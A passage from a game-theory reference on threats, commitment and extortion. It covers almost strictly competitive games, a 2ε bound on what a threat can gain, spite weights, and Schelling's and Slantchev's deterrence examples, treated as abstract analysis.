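We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander whose payoff cancels out the sum of theirs. Suppose a builder earns 110 from repairs if the extortionist wrecks the shop, and otherwise earns nothing. The three payoffs now add up to zero in every outcome, but the extortionist and the shopkeeper are in the same position as before. A constant total protects players from threats only when there are two of them, because with more players it doesn't make their preferences completely opposed.

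### Whether complete opposition is necessary

Threats can also be useless between players who have something in common. Suppose the two neighbours, who would both rather exchange favours than do nothing, choose once and at the same time. Each can hurt the other only by withholding his favour, which saves him the trouble of doing it. Neither can inflict a harm that he would rather not inflict, so neither has anything to threaten with.

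Aumann described a class of games with this kind of protection in 1961. He called them *almost strictly competitive*, and Raychaudhuri (1994), in *Essays on Game Theory and its Application to Social Discrimination and Segregation*, later extended the idea. Aumann compared Nash equilibria with what he called *twisted equilibria*, in which neither player can lower the *other's* payoff by changing only his own strategy. A two-player game is almost strictly competitive if it meets two conditions:

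- At least one pair of strategies is both a Nash equilibrium and a twisted equilibrium.
- The payoffs that occur in Nash equilibria are the same as those that occur in twisted equilibria.

The neighbours' game meets both conditions. When neither neighbour does the favour, neither would gain by doing it, and neither could hurt the other by doing it. No other pair of strategies is an equilibrium of either kind. Raychaudhuri's example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma for any number of players, has a similar structure.

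To see why this makes threats useless, suppose that a pair of strategies is both a Nash equilibrium and a twisted equilibrium, and that it gives the target a payoff of v. Because the equilibrium is twisted, the threatener can't lower her payoff while she keeps to her strategy, so she can guarantee v. She also can't get more than v while he keeps to his strategy, because it is a Nash equilibrium. So v is both the most that she can guarantee and the least to which he can hold her, as in a zero-sum game.

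She gets at least v in every Nash equilibrium, since she could otherwise switch to the strategy that guarantees it. In a twisted equilibrium, her strategy guarantees the payoff she gets, so that payoff is at most v. If both kinds of equilibrium have the same payoffs, she must get exactly v in all of them.

The shopkeeper's security level is much worse than paying 40, so resisting doesn't help her. But in an almost strictly competitive game, the target's security level is as good as her payoff in any equilibrium, so the threatener can't use the prospect of a worse payoff to change what she does.

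### A shared disaster that neither player can cause

Raychaudhuri relaxed the second of Aumann's conditions. Every Nash equilibrium payoff must still occur in some twisted equilibrium, but there may be twisted equilibria with other payoffs. He gave this example of a game that meets only the weaker condition:

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
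| First player chooses B | 4, 6 | 1, 1 |

A player who chooses A always gets at least 5, and she gets 6 if the other player tries to punish her by choosing B. Threatening to choose B therefore gives her no reason to avoid A, even though both players want to avoid the outcome in which each gets 1.

At the single-lane bridge, a driver who commits to going gets his best outcome, because the other driver then has to wait. Here, a player who commits to B gets only 4, rather than the 5 he would have got without the commitment, because the other player will choose A. By going, the driver can take the crossing from an opponent who plays safe, but choosing B only makes such an opponent better off. An outcome that is disastrous for both players is therefore not enough to make threats useful.

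### Games in which hurting others always pays

*Unilaterally competitive games* (Kats and Thisse, 1992) studies games in which a player who changes strategy can't gain without making the others worse off. In the broader class of *weakly unilaterally competitive* games, a change that benefits the player who makes it never benefits anyone else, and a change that makes no difference to that player makes no difference to anyone. A move that hurts the player who makes it therefore can't hurt the others, but a threatener needs a move that hurts both himself and his target.

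The definition also works for more than two players. De Wolf gave the example of three sellers who can each charge 89, 95 or 99 for the same product. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price share them equally. In equilibrium they all charge 89 and earn about 29.7 each. They would all prefer to charge 99 and earn 33 each, so they have a common interest. But any price cut that takes customers from the others is also profitable for the seller who makes it.

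De Wolf proved that if a weakly unilaterally competitive game has a Nash equilibrium, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Each player can guarantee this payoff even if all the others act together against them. So having three players doesn't always make threats possible. Threats were possible in the vote because Anna could lower Ben's payoff and her own while raising Carl's, which the definition excludes. De Wolf also noted that the stricter version of the property is very restrictive if players can randomise, so these games may be rather special.

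Their protection also depends on the options available. Suppose one of the sellers could charge 5. When all three are charging 89, he could threaten to drop to 5, which would cut his own earnings from 29.7 to 5 and the others' to nothing. Complete opposition is more robust, because if two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, they still do when the players move in a different order, learn more about each other's choices or gain new ways of reaching the same outcomes.

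Players who have no use for threats may still gain from other commitments. Leonardos and Melolidakis proved that the first player gains nothing from commitment in weakly unilaterally competitive games, which include all strictly competitive ones. But in some almost strictly competitive games, the first player does gain. Their main example is the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim an amount from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but whoever claimed less gets a bonus of 2 and the other pays a penalty of 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both claim 2.

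If one traveller can bind himself to claim 100, the other's best reply is 99. The first then gets 97 and the second gets 101, so both do far better than in the equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis found that the best commitment is a mixed strategy that gives both travellers the same payoff, close to the best they could achieve together. The commitment works by making a high claim attractive to the other traveller, without threatening him.

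### Identical interests

Threats are also useless between players who agree about everything. A threatener wants the target to do something the target would rather not do. If their preferences are identical, no such action exists, so the first two conditions for a threat can't both hold. The players may still need to communicate. Two friends who have lost each other in a city both want to meet, but each has to guess where the other will go. A message naming a place would solve their problem, and adding a threat to it would achieve nothing.

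Schelling pointed out that a partner might nevertheless threaten to sabotage a joint project unless he is paid. Suppose two partners will each earn 100 from a project, and one threatens to ruin it unless the other gives him 30 of her share. If she pays, he gets 130 and she gets 70. If he ruins the project, they both get nothing. They both want the project to succeed, but the possibility of a payment gives them something to disagree about. All four conditions for a threat then hold, even though he would lose as much as she would if he carried it out.

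Partners with the same goal can also disagree about how to reach it. For example, two hikers may care only about both getting down a mountain safely. Each thinks a different path is safer, but both would rather take either path together than spend the night on the summit. One could threaten to stay where he is unless they take the path he prefers. They want the same outcome, but their different beliefs give them conflicting preferences about what to do.

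## How much a threat can gain as preferences approach complete opposition

The extortionist can use a threat to take almost 100 from a shopkeeper who cares only about her own money, but he could gain nothing if their preferences were completely opposed. Between these cases, the gain shrinks steadily if "nearly opposed" means the players' payoffs almost add up to a constant. If it means they disagree about everything except one disaster, the gain depends on what they are competing for, and the possible loss can be far larger.

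### The 2ε bound

The bound below is this reference's own derivation, and so are the worked examples that follow. Take a two-player game in which the payoffs add up to within ε of zero in every outcome, and let v be the threatener's security level. Suppose that he commits himself to any plan he likes, the target learns what it is, and she then does whatever is best for her. His expected payoff is at most v + 2ε, for these reasons:

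1. By the minimax theorem, the target has a strategy that keeps his expected payoff at or below v, whatever he does.
2. If she plays that strategy, her own expected payoff is at least −v − ε, because the two payoffs add up to at least −ε.
3. Her best reply to his plan must therefore give her at least −v − ε too.
4. The two payoffs add up to at most ε, so he gets at most ε + v + ε, which is v + 2ε.

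The threatener would get at least v by playing rationally without a threat, so a threat can't improve on that by more than 2ε. When ε is zero, he gets exactly v, as in any zero-sum game.

The bound also has a more intuitive explanation. Carrying out a threat hurts both players, so it lowers the sum of their payoffs by their combined loss. If no two outcomes have sums that differ by more than 2ε, that combined loss can't exceed 2ε. The target won't give up more to avoid the punishment than she would lose from it.

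Some games reach the bound. In this one the payoffs add up to 1 or −1, so ε is 1:

| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| She complies | 2 | −1 |
| She refuses and he spares her | 0 | 1 |
| She refuses and he punishes her | 0 | −1 |

The threatener's security level, the payoff he can guarantee himself, is only 0 because the target can always refuse. If he commits to punishing refusal, she gets −1 whether she complies or refuses. If she breaks the tie by complying, he gets 2, which is 2ε more than his security level.

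The example doesn't really depend on the tie. Suppose compliance gives him 1.8 and her −0.8, and punishment gives him −0.1 and her −0.9. She now strictly prefers complying to being punished, he would rather spare her than punish her, and the payoffs still add up to 1 or −1. He gains 1.8, and smaller adjustments would bring his gain as close to 2 as we like.

### Using the bound

We have to calculate v for the game the players are actually in, including its order of moves. If Even sees Odd's penny before choosing, for example, Even's security level is 1 instead of 0, so the penny Even wins isn't a gain from commitment.

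When ε = 0, the bound is the known result that commitment gains nothing in a zero-sum game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states this for commitments to mixed strategies. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) proves it for games with an explicit order of moves, where the committed player may randomise at each move. A player who can't randomise may do worse, and *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) shows that in matching pennies they can't make up the loss by offering the other player payments.

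The bound doesn't require the two players' payoffs to share a common unit. Multiplying the target's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change her choices, so we can use whichever scale makes the sums of the players' payoffs vary least. The distance from a constant sum, introduced earlier as a measure of opposition, is the ε on that scale when the threatener's payoffs run from 0 to 1. A threat can therefore gain him at most 2ε times the difference between his worst and best payoffs.

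In the pennies variant ε is 0.05, so a threat could gain Even at most one unit out of ten. Commitment actually gains Even nothing there, whether the players choose at the same time or Even sees Odd's penny first. At the single-lane bridge ε is 0.5, so the bound is the full difference in payoff between a collision and crossing first, which is already the most a driver could gain.

Threats can gain little even when the payoffs aren't close to a constant sum in every outcome. In *A competitive search game with a moving target* (2020), the first of two players to find a moving object wins, and both lose if neither finds it. But if either player's strategy is within ε of the best reply to the other's, someone finds the object with probability at least 1 − nε, where n is the number of places it could be. With ten places and an ε of 0.001, the probability is at least 99 per cent. Neither player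 can usefully threaten the other with a fruitless search, because the other can almost guarantee that the search succeeds.

### Extortion between spiteful players

We can model increasingly opposed preferences by giving the extortionist and the shopkeeper a *spite weight*, β. Each player's utility is their own money minus β times the other's. At β = 0 they care only about their own money, and at β = 1 they care only about the difference between their money and the other's. The attack costs the extortionist c = 10 and harms the shopkeeper by h = 100. He demands a payment of t, which can't exceed 100 because that is all she has.

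| | Extortionist's utility | Shopkeeper's utility |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | (1 + β)t | −(1 + β)t |
| She refuses and he walks away | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses and he attacks | βh − c | −(h − βc) |

Both prefer the payment to the attack when

βh − c < (1 + β)t < h − βc.

The distance between the two ends is (1 − β)(h + c), the joint surplus from avoiding the attack. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion to bargaining over gains from trade, since a payment in exchange for not attacking leaves both sides better off than the attack would. Spite reduces those gains, to zero at β = 1.

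| β | Value of attacking, to him | Payments both prefer to an attack | Most he can gain over his best alternative | 2ε bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | up to 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 0 | up to 90 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 26.7 to 63.3 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 42.1 to 47.9 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 90 | none | 0 | 0 |

At the top of each range she is indifferent, so in practice he would have to ask for slightly less. The bound holds because their utilities add up to (1 − β) times their total money, which is 0 without an attack and −110 with one. When β is 0.1 or more, the largest payment he can demand gives him the full gain the bound allows.

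As β approaches 1, the payments that both would prefer to an attack approach 45 rather than zero. At β = 0.9, a payment of 45 gives him a utility of 85.5 instead of the 80 he would get by attacking, and leaves her with −85.5 instead of −91. At β = 1, the same payment would leave each of them as well off as an attack, so neither would have a reason to prefer the payment.

### From threats to warnings

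In this example, threats in the strict sense disappear long before preferences are completely opposed. Once β is greater than c/h, which is 0.1 here, the extortionist would rather attack than walk away, so his announcement is a warning and he needs no commitment to make it believable. But he would still enjoy wrecking the shop after the shopkeeper had paid him, so paying helps her only if he can commit to leaving it alone.

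Strict threats remain possible at higher β when the attack would harm him nearly as much as her. If it would harm him by 90 and her by 100, he prefers walking away to attacking as long as β is below 0.9. At β = 0.8, he can still demand up to about 15.6, compared with 100 if neither were spiteful.

For a bidder who dislikes her rival's profit, raising the price he pays is worthwhile in itself. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) studied such bidders in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*. In one of their examples, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder who isn't spiteful should bid what the object is worth to her. Suppose instead that she minds her rival's profit as much as she values her own. If her rival bids honestly, and his valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she should bid halfway between her own valuation and 1.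 If the object is worth 0.4 to her, she bids 0.7. She will sometimes overpay, but on average she gains more from raising the price her rival pays when he wins. She doesn't demand anything from him, and he doesn't need to know what she is doing.

### Where spite comes from, and how much there is

Spite in this sense doesn't require malice. Morgan and colleagues note that a bidder may want to weaken a competitor for sound commercial reasons. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, give the example of a closed market, where a competitor's loss today is likely to be one's own gain later. In their model, bidders maximise a weighted average of their own profit and their competitors' losses, and equal weights correspond to β = 1. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that developers could accidentally produce spiteful AI systems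 by selecting whichever system scores highest against the others, because hurting a rival then works as well as improving one's own score.

The two players may be spiteful to different degrees. If their weights are β₁ and β₂, each between −1 and 1, there is a payment that both prefer to an attack whenever β₁ × β₂ is less than 1. So a deal is impossible only if both are completely spiteful. For example, if the extortionist is completely spiteful but the shopkeeper cares only about her own money, both prefer any payment between 45 and 100 to an attack.

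Weights above 1 go beyond complete opposition. If β is 2 and both players lose 100, each has a utility of −100 + 2 × 100 = 100. Both players prefer this outcome to one in which neither loses anything, so they again have a common interest.

In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) estimated people's actual weights, mainly from the *ultimatum game*. In this game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. In the terms used here, he settled on weights of 0.9 for 20 per cent of players, 0.22 for 52 per cent, and −0.29 for the remaining 28 per cent, who were altruistic. Two people with weights of 0.22 would both prefer any payment between about 10 and 80 to an attack on the shop.

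These figures are probably too high to apply outside the laboratory. A weight of 0.22 implies that someone would give up to 22 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and most people would then wreck the shop for its own sake. Levine chose his values from a range that fitted the data, and he warned that his linear formula would be unsuitable for large stakes.

He also found that no fixed weight explained how people played. Players who were spiteful enough to reject $3 out of $10 should have demanded more than they did when they proposed. He therefore let each player's weight depend partly on how spiteful they believed the other to be. If that is right, an extortionist's demand may make his target more spiteful. The most the shopkeeper would pay falls from 100 to about 63 if her weight rises from 0 to 0.5, even if the extortionist's weight doesn't change.

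### When the players care about each other

A negative β means that each player is pleased by the other's gains. At β = −0.5, a payment of 100 raises the extortionist's utility by only 50, because he minds the shopkeeper's loss, and attacking would lower his utility by 60. At β = −0.9, he has little to gain by asking, because the payment raises his utility by only 10, and attacking would lower it by 100. The shopkeeper would readily give in if she believed him, since paying would lower her utility by only 10, while an attack would lower it by 109.

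He also has to consider the chance that she refuses. If he is committed to attacking and demands the full 100, the threat is worthwhile at β = 0 as long as that chance is below 91 per cent. The limit falls to 45 per cent at β = −0.5 and to 9 per cent at β = −0.9. Threats are therefore most useful somewhere between complete opposition and identical interests. In this example, the most he can gain rises from nothing at β = −1 (complete opposition) to 100 at β = 0, then falls back to nothing at β = 1 (identical interests).

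*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* offers a different way to judge when extortion is attractive. In its example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000. The page calculates three ratios:

- Alice's possible gain is 2 times her possible loss.
- Paying would cost Bob 0.11 times what he would lose, on top of that, if she pressed the button.
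- The button would harm Bob 20 times as much as it would cost Alice.

The page suggests that extortion works well only if the first and third ratios are above 1 and the second is below 1. If the first ratio is above 1, Alice's gain is greater than her loss, so a committed threat is worthwhile even if Bob is as likely to refuse as to pay. If the second is below 1, Bob should pay whenever he thinks Alice is at least 50 per cent likely to press the button. With these numbers, he should pay if the chance is above 10 per cent. The cut-offs are therefore rules of thumb for players who are very unsure of each other, and extortion can work outside them if the players are more confident.

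The third ratio is harder to justify because, as Schelling pointed out, a target who believes a threat needs to compare only her own payoffs. According to the page, there seems to be no fundamental obstacle to a threat that would harm Alice as much as Bob. The page also recommends making people's values more alike to lower this ratio. In the shop, the ratio does fall, from 10 at β = 0 to 1.75 at β = −0.5. The recommendation therefore seems sound, but mainly because shared values reduce what the extortionist gains from a payment and increase what he loses from an attack.

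### A small prize and a large disaster

Suppose two rivals are competing for a prize worth 10, which each is equally likely to win, and either can cause a disaster that lowers each one's payoff by 1,000. One commits himself to causing it unless the other gives up the prize. If she gives in, his expected payoff rises from 5 to 10. Threatening a worse disaster wouldn't increase his gain, because the prize is worth only 10.

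Small doubts can change what each player should do in this contest. When neither player is spiteful, she should give in if she thinks the chance that he will carry out the threat is above about 0.5 per cent. But he should make the threat only if the chance that she refuses is below about 0.5 per cent. If he carries it out, they are 2,010 worse off in total, 201 times the value of the prize.

The 2ε bound doesn't help here because the disaster makes ε very large. When payoffs almost add up to a constant, a failed threat can't do much more damage than a successful one could have gained, but the damage from a shared disaster has no such limit. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* similarly argues that during the Cold War, it would have made little sense for one side to demand money under threat of a nuclear attack, since the other could retaliate and the threatener had far too much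 to lose.

A player may even have reason to keep the possible disaster large. Schelling observed that America's willingness to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons depended on its confidence that the war would stay limited. The Soviet Union might therefore refuse to discuss limits in advance, to make America more cautious. He compared this to two parachutists in a plane, one of whom avoids discussing where they would meet on the ground. The other will then be careful not to endanger the plane, because if they had to jump, they might never find each other.

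Spite makes the contest much more dangerous. Suppose a player must either concede the prize or hold out, and holding out wins the prize unless the disaster happens. Her payoff from winning is 10, whatever the value of β. Her payoff from conceding is −10β, because her rival gets the prize. Her payoff from the disaster is −1,000(1 − β), because she takes some satisfaction in her rival's loss.

| β | Utility of conceding | Utility of the disaster | Highest chance of disaster worth risking |
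|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | −5 | −500 | 3% |
| 0.9 | −9 | −100 | 17% |
| 0.99 | −9.9 | −10 | 99.5% |

At β = 0.99, she thinks the disaster is hardly worse than losing the prize, so the threat gives her almost no reason to concede. She also has almost no reason to avoid the disaster, even though each player would still lose 1,000.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes both effects: a spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less and gets more satisfaction from winning one. It adds that spite doesn't by definition increase the expected harm from conflict. In this contest, spite makes each player willing to run a greater risk, but a player who expects the other to hold out might concede sooner if he is the less spiteful of the two. If both are nearly completely spiteful, neither has much reason to concede.

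### Are variable-sum games more dangerous?

The LessWrong post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* argues that zero-sum games are "relatively harmless" because each player can play a minimax strategy. On this view, games in which the players' total payoff can vary are the ones that lead people to "nuke" their neighbours, so a mixture of conflict and common interest can be more vicious than pure conflict.

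This is right about disasters that nobody wants, since completely opposed players can't use mutual ruin to pressure each other. The difference is clearest when an attack costs the attacker more than the target. Suppose wrecking the shop would cost the extortionist 300 and the shopkeeper 100. If he were completely spiteful, he would never do it, because it would leave him 200 further behind her. But an extortionist who cares only about his own money might commit himself to wrecking the shop unless she paid, and would have to do it if she refused.

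Complete opposition is far from harmless, though. Suppose that the attack costs him 10 and harms her by 100, and that both are completely spiteful. He will certainly wreck the shop, because any payment large enough to give him a reason to stop would be worse for her than the attack. If both care only about money, he will wreck it only if he has made a threat and the threat has failed. Their combined loss is 110 in the first case, and in the second their expected loss is 110 times the chance that he wrecks the shop.

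This loss is easy to overlook because the utilities of two completely spiteful players add up to zero with or without the attack. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) shows what can happen when such utilities are treated as a measure of success. Karev modelled natural selection among populations with different degrees of spite, playing versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Selection favoured populations with no spite when players who betrayed each other each got 1, but favoured complete spite when they each lost 2. The model counts spite-adjusted payoffs as reproductive success, so two completely spiteful players who each lose 2 each have an adjusted payoff of −2 + 2, or 0, and appear to have lost nothing.

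## When a threat is believed, and why it may be carried out

The gains worked out so far depend on the threatener having bound himself to his plan and the target knowing it. If he hasn't bound himself, the shopkeeper expects him to walk away after a refusal, so she refuses. He foresees this and doesn't threaten her. Game theorists call this reasoning back from the last decision *backward induction*. It eliminates the equilibrium in which she pays, because in that equilibrium she expects him to carry out a threat that he would not choose to carry out.

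Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes threats as inherently implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. He lists four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he doesn't follow through, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). The first two change what he will actually do if the victim refuses, while the others may change only what she expects.

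### Giving oneself a reason to attack

Suppose the extortionist leaves a deposit with a third party, and loses it if the shopkeeper refuses and he spares her. The deposit has to be more than 10. A deposit of 8 would achieve nothing, because he would still lose less by giving it up than by attacking.

He could also hand the decision to someone else. Schelling suggests an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so, and mentions giving sadists the power to punish. A machine would be more reliable, but a false alarm could set it off. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes how the United States handled this danger during the Cold War. In a crisis, its bombers would fly to fixed points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental war less likely, but it left the final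 decision with people who might not want to give that order.

A player can also destroy his own alternatives. In one of Slantchev's examples, two states each decide whether to escalate a crisis. If both escalate, each gets −5. A state that escalates alone gets 1 and its rival gets −1, and if neither escalates both get 0. In one equilibrium, each escalates with 20 per cent probability and has an expected payoff of −0.2. But if one state can first make it impossible for itself to back down, its rival must choose between −1 and −5. The rival backs down, and the first state gets 1.

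The American troops in Western Europe worked in a similar way. There were too few of them to stop the Soviet army, but it could not invade without killing them, and Slantchev argues that the United States would then have had to fight even if it cared little about Europe. Such a force is called a *tripwire*. The troops also made it harder for the Soviet Union to take over gradually, in steps too small to justify a war, a method Slantchev calls *salami tactics*. It would have had to attack on a scale that left no doubt about what it was doing.

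Schelling recommends a version of salami tactics for threateners too. If a government threatens to end all aid to a country that misuses any of it, the country may not believe the threat, because ending the aid would hurt both of them. A small cut after each small misuse hurts the donor much less, and the first few cuts make later ones easier to believe. He also advises threateners to avoid loopholes. Once the target has refused, both players want a way out of the commitment, and a target who can see one in advance has less to fear. So it is better to tie a threat to something visible, such as carrying a weapon, than to an intention.

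A threatener who deals with many targets may attack to protect his reputation. Wrecking one shop costs the extortionist 10, but may be worthwhile if it persuades another shopkeeper to pay 40. Slantchev notes that this works only if the players care enough about the future, expect to keep dealing with each other, and treat conduct in one dispute as evidence about the next. Backward induction can also remove the motive to protect a reputation if everyone knows which shop is last. The extortionist has no reason to attack that shop after a refusal, so its owner can refuse. Attacking the second-last shop would then achieve nothing either, and so on back to the first. Real targets rarely know which shop is last or how much the extortionist minds the cost of an attack, so attacking to protect a reputation can still be worthwhile.

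The target also has a reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages other extortionists.

### The promise inside a threat

A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if complying makes the harm less likely. Let p be the chance that the extortionist attacks if the shopkeeper refuses, and s the chance that he attacks even if she pays. If she cares only about her own money, she should pay a demand of t when

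t < (p − s) × h,

where h is the harm the attack would do her. If he is certain to attack after a refusal but also has a 70 per cent chance of attacking after she pays, she should pay no more than 30 to avoid a loss of 100. So every threat contains a promise of restraint, whether or not the threatener states it.

Schelling gives the example of twenty men held up by a robber with six bullets. They could threaten to rush him together, and he might believe them. But he has no reason to surrender if he expects them to kill him afterwards, so they must also commit to sparing him.

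If the extortionist cares only about money, this promise needs no backing, because wrecking the shop after she has paid would cost him 10 and gain him nothing. But if his spite weight, β, is above 0.1, he wants to attack whether or not she has paid. The table shows how large a deposit he would have to risk losing to a third party if he spared her after she refused, or if he attacked her after she paid.

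| β | Deposit to back the threat | Deposit to back the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 10 | none |
| 0.05 | more than 5 | none |
| 0.2 | none | more than 10 |
| 0.5 | none | more than 40 |
| 0.9 | none | more than 80 |

As their preferences become more opposed, the target finds it easier to believe that the threatener will attack and harder to believe that he will stop. Hiring a henchman who enjoys wrecking shops has the same drawback. It makes the threat believable, but the shopkeeper has to wonder whether anyone can restrain him once she has paid.

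Promises of this kind are hard to secure because no court will enforce an extortionist's contract. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. If the prisoner has a secret that could be used to blackmail him, he can confess it to the kidnapper. Otherwise, he might commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, so that each could incriminate the other.

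An older method is to hand over hostages. Schelling argues that a country that leaves its own population undefended has in effect given its enemy hostages without moving anyone. Slantchev explains the American and Soviet agreement not to build missile defences this way. Each side could survive a first strike and retaliate against cities the other had left exposed, so neither had much reason to strike first or to fear that the other would.

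Paying in instalments can help too, because an extortionist who attacks early loses the later payments. But after the last payment, he has no more payments to lose. Slantchev illustrates the problem with a simplified peace process in which Israel hands over land in stages and the Palestinians provide security in return. Both would rather complete the process than never begin it. But at the final stage Israel does better by keeping the remaining land. Expecting this, the Palestinians stop one step earlier, so Israel stops one step before that. By backward induction, the process never starts. Slantchev expects real opponents, who are unsure of each other's incentives, to take a few steps and stop before the end.

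### Whether a threat must hurt the target more

Luce and Raiffa summed up threats in the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." They thought that if both players could make plausible threats, the result would depend on their "bargaining personalities". Schelling objected that the target needs to compare only her own payoffs, as the driver of the new car showed. He also quotes a history of India on the Bhats and Chárans, bards who escorted treasure through dangerous country. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to gash his own limbs and finally to stab himself in the heart. The robbers would lose far less than he would, but the disgrace and the fear of having his blood on their heads usually stopped them.

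Slantchev makes the same point with a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States blockades Cuba, and the Soviet Union can retreat, for a payoff of −2, or run the blockade. If it runs the blockade, the United States must choose between giving way, for a payoff of −15, and a war that gives each side −10. The United States would fight, so the Soviet Union retreats. Slantchev then changes the Soviet payoff from war to −5, which makes war twice as bad for the United States as for the Soviet Union. The outcome is the same, because the Soviet Union still prefers −2 to −5 and the United States still prefers −10 to −15. The United States' own losses from war would matter if they made war worse for it than giving way, because it would not then fight.

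The comparison of harms matters when the threatener is spiteful. A completely spiteful threatener (β = 1) wants to attack for its own sake only if the attack hurts her more than it hurts him. Luce and Raiffa's phrase is therefore a good test of whether he would attack without a commitment, but it is no test of whether a player who cares only about his own payoff can use a threat.

Schelling suspected that the examples in *Games and Decisions* had misled its authors. These were games in which each player has only two strategies, and he claimed that no such game gives both players a use for a threat. On this view, the second player's threat looked implausible only because that player had no need for one. Schelling considered a threat useful if it gives a player more than he could get by simply moving first or second.

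By that criterion alone, the claim is false. Consider again the two neighbours who can each do a favour that lowers his own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Without a commitment, neither does the favour, whoever moves first, and both get 0. But if either commits to doing the favour if and only if he receives one, the other will do it first and both will get 2. The neighbours have a use for a promise but not for a threat, since refusing to help someone who hasn't helped you requires no commitment.

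The claim is correct for threats in the strict sense, provided that neither player randomises or is indifferent between outcomes. In a game like the shop, the threatener would rather spare the target whatever she does. For her to have a threat of this kind too, one of her two actions must be better for her whatever he does. That action must be refusing, because she would refuse if she knew he would spare her. Without threats, then, she refuses and he spares her. He has only one other action, so her threat could only make him harm her, and his own threat works only because she wants to avoid that. If he needs a promise as well as a threat, she still has nothing to gain from a threat, because she already gets her best outcome when nobody makes a commitment.

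When each player has three strategies, both can have a use for a threat. Schelling constructed a game in which the first player must risk a penalty of 3 to make his threat believable and the second must risk 4. If the only penalty available is between 3 and 4, only the first player can make a threat. If a penalty larger than 4 is available to both, whoever uses it first wins. The first player's threat can succeed even though carrying it out would hurt him more than it would hurt the second player.

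### Leaving something to chance

A threatener often doesn't need to make the attack certain. Suppose the extortionist cares only about money, demands 20, and commits to attacking with probability q if the shopkeeper refuses. Refusing then costs her 100q on average, so she should pay if q is above 0.2. Ellsberg called this threshold the target's *critical risk*, which is the same idea as Hausken's risk limit. Here it equals the demand divided by the harm.

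If she is certain to give in, reducing the probability saves him nothing, because he never has to attack. The benefit comes from targets who refuse anyway. If a share r of them never yield and each attack costs him c, the threat is worthwhile when

(1 − r)t > r × q × c.

If attacking costs the threatener 10 and he attacks 25 per cent of the targets who hold out, the threat is worthwhile only if r, the share who hold out, is below 0.89. If he were certain to attack, r would have to be below 0.67. The difference is proportionally larger when attacking costs more. At a cost of 300, a threat he is certain to carry out is worthwhile only if fewer than about 6 per cent of targets hold out, but with a 25 per cent chance of attack the limit is about 21 per cent.

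The advantage of randomising depends on how much the target would have to give up. In another of Slantchev's examples, a challenger has started a crisis and the defender must decide whether to resist at the risk of war. A weak challenger loses 20 by backing down and 25 if war breaks out, so only a risk above 80 per cent will deter him. A tough challenger will attack regardless. Threatening certain war is worthwhile for the defender if the chance of facing a tough challenger is below 80 per cent. Threatening a carefully chosen risk of war instead raises that limit to only about 83 per cent. The extortionist gains much more from randomising because he demands only a fifth of what he could destroy.

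But the extortionist can't just announce a 25 per cent chance of attack and keep the decision for himself. After a refusal he would still prefer not to attack, so she would put the true chance at zero. He needs a random device that he can't overrule, or a danger that neither of them fully controls. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates until an accident is quite possible, and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it. The threat depends on speeds that are dangerous but not necessarily fatal. The driver must also accept some risk before the hitchhiker has time to comply.

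Slantchev explains the difference between certain and uncertain punishment with a modified game of chess. If one player moves a knight across the middle of the board and the other moves a queen across, both suffer a disaster worse than losing. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the other player would have to cause the disaster himself. Rational players therefore never reach it. Now suppose instead that a referee rolls a die after each move that leaves both pieces across, and the disaster happens only on a six. A player may be willing to cross second and face a one-in-six risk in the hope that his opponent will withdraw. If neither player withdraws, the chance of disaster within four rolls is just over 50 per cent.

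Schelling interpreted limited war in much the same way. Fighting a small war, or introducing a new weapon into one, increases the chance of a general war that neither government wants. A government can therefore threaten its enemy with that risk even if it would never deliberately start a general war. If the enemy ignores the threat, general war is still only a possibility.

Frightening a target can be dangerous when it can attack first. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which Ellsberg based on his 1959 lectures on coercion, deals with two nuclear powers that must each strike or wait. Suppose one values peace at 0, striking first at −50 and being struck first at −100. If it thinks the chance that the other will strike is more than 50 per cent, it does better to strike first. A threat made without a believable promise of restraint could push its estimate above 50 per cent and cause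 the attack the threat was meant to prevent.

### Why rational players carry out costly threats

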